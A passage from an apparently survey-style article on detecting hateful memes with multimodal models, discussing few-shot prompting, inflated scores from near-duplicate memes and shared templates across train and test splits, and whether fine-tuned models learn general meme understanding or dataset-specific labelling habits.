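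A single example of each label, chosen by native speakers, sometimes helped a great deal. With English instructions, InstructBLIP's average F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.58, while Gemini's hardly changed. The examples probably showed a weak model what kind of answer the task required, since one hateful and one harmless meme can't teach a model much about Bengali or Arabic culture.

### Copies in the test set

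A model's score on its own dataset may also be too high, usually because the test set contains copies of training memes. The inflated score would make the drop on other datasets look larger than it is. Suppose 20% of test memes have a near-copy in the training set, and a model labels 95% of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, five points higher than its accuracy on new memes.

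*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that most image datasets have this problem, and that models memorise near-identical pictures as well as exact copies. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) warns of the same problem in social media posts. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which uses images made from computer viruses and other malware, models were more accurate on test images that had a near-copy in the training data, by 22 points in one dataset, 16 in another and only 2 in a third. Malware images are only loosely comparable to memes, and images with many copies may also be easier to classify anyway.

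Meme researchers do check their datasets for copies. *MOMENTA* used two de-duplication programs and kept the sharpest version of each meme. Li and colleagues kept near-duplicates together when they split the data for HarmTrace, but they let a template appear in both the training and test sets if the text or picture had changed. That is reasonable, because a detector will encounter old templates with new text every day. But if most uses of a template in the dataset are hateful, a model can label the next one correctly by recognising the picture.

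Bates and colleagues wrote a program, TSplit, that prevents this by putting all memes with the same template on the same side of the split. It assigns each meme to the closest template in their collection, unless the meme is further from that template than the template's known examples typically are. Templates are common enough for this grouping to matter. Among the closest matches between the collection and Memotion 3, a dataset of Hindi and English memes, 62% were a template or a customised version of one, compared with 30% for MAMI.

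In their first experiments, though, Bates and colleagues used TSplit to choose more varied training memes and kept each dataset's original test set. These experiments test whether variety helps a model learn, but they don't measure how much repeated templates inflate the published scores.

The RA-HMD vote would benefit from copies more than most methods, because it works by finding the most similar labelled memes. Even after de-duplication, its good result on HarMeme could come partly from memes that repeat a template or a joke.

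### Understanding, or a dataset's habits?

Fine-tuning might teach a model to understand memes better, or it might teach the labelling habits of one group of annotators. Ordinary fine-tuning's failure to transfer is evidence for the second explanation. A model that had learned how a caption changes a picture's meaning should have improved at least a little on MAMI and HarMeme, where the same skill applies.

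The results on Harm-P suggest the same thing. GPT-4o was 63.1% accurate on it, even with a specific prompt, but a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.6% after training on 3,020 examples. The smaller model probably learned a regular pattern in Harm-P's labels that differs from how GPT-4o interprets "harmful". So few examples are unlikely to have made it that much better than GPT-4o at understanding political jokes.

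Mei and colleagues also trained one model on all six datasets together, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of the model trained on that dataset alone. If the datasets taught a shared skill, training on all of them should have raised accuracy on MultiOFF, the smallest, but it went from 71.1% to 70.4%, a difference of one meme out of 149 in the test set. The result suggests that a model can learn six separate sets of patterns at once, which is useful to a platform with six policies.

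The vote on HarMeme is the best evidence that models learn something more general. Training on Hateful Memes raised the vote's AUROC from 0.801 to 0.888 with the same voters and labels. HarMeme's labelling habits can't explain that difference, because the model never trained on them. MemeLogos also did much better on PrideMM with rules drawn from another dataset, without needing any PrideMM labels.

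Poor transfer is also weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems, because a model trained on Hateful Memes could interpret every HarMeme meme correctly and still mislabel some by applying its learned definition of "hateful" instead of HarMeme's definition of "harmful". Annotators could test this by relabelling HarMeme's test memes according to the Hateful Memes guidelines. If the model scored well on the new labels, most of its errors on the original ones would be due to the difference in definitions.

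From the results so far, training seems to improve how a model represents memes in general, but the boundary it learns between hateful and harmless memes is mostly specific to the dataset. Even the general improvement is uncertain, because a model may place memes close together only because they share a topic. A vote among the nearest memes will then correctly classify a hateful meme about a politician if annotators labeled most other memes about that politician hateful, whether or not the model understood the meme.
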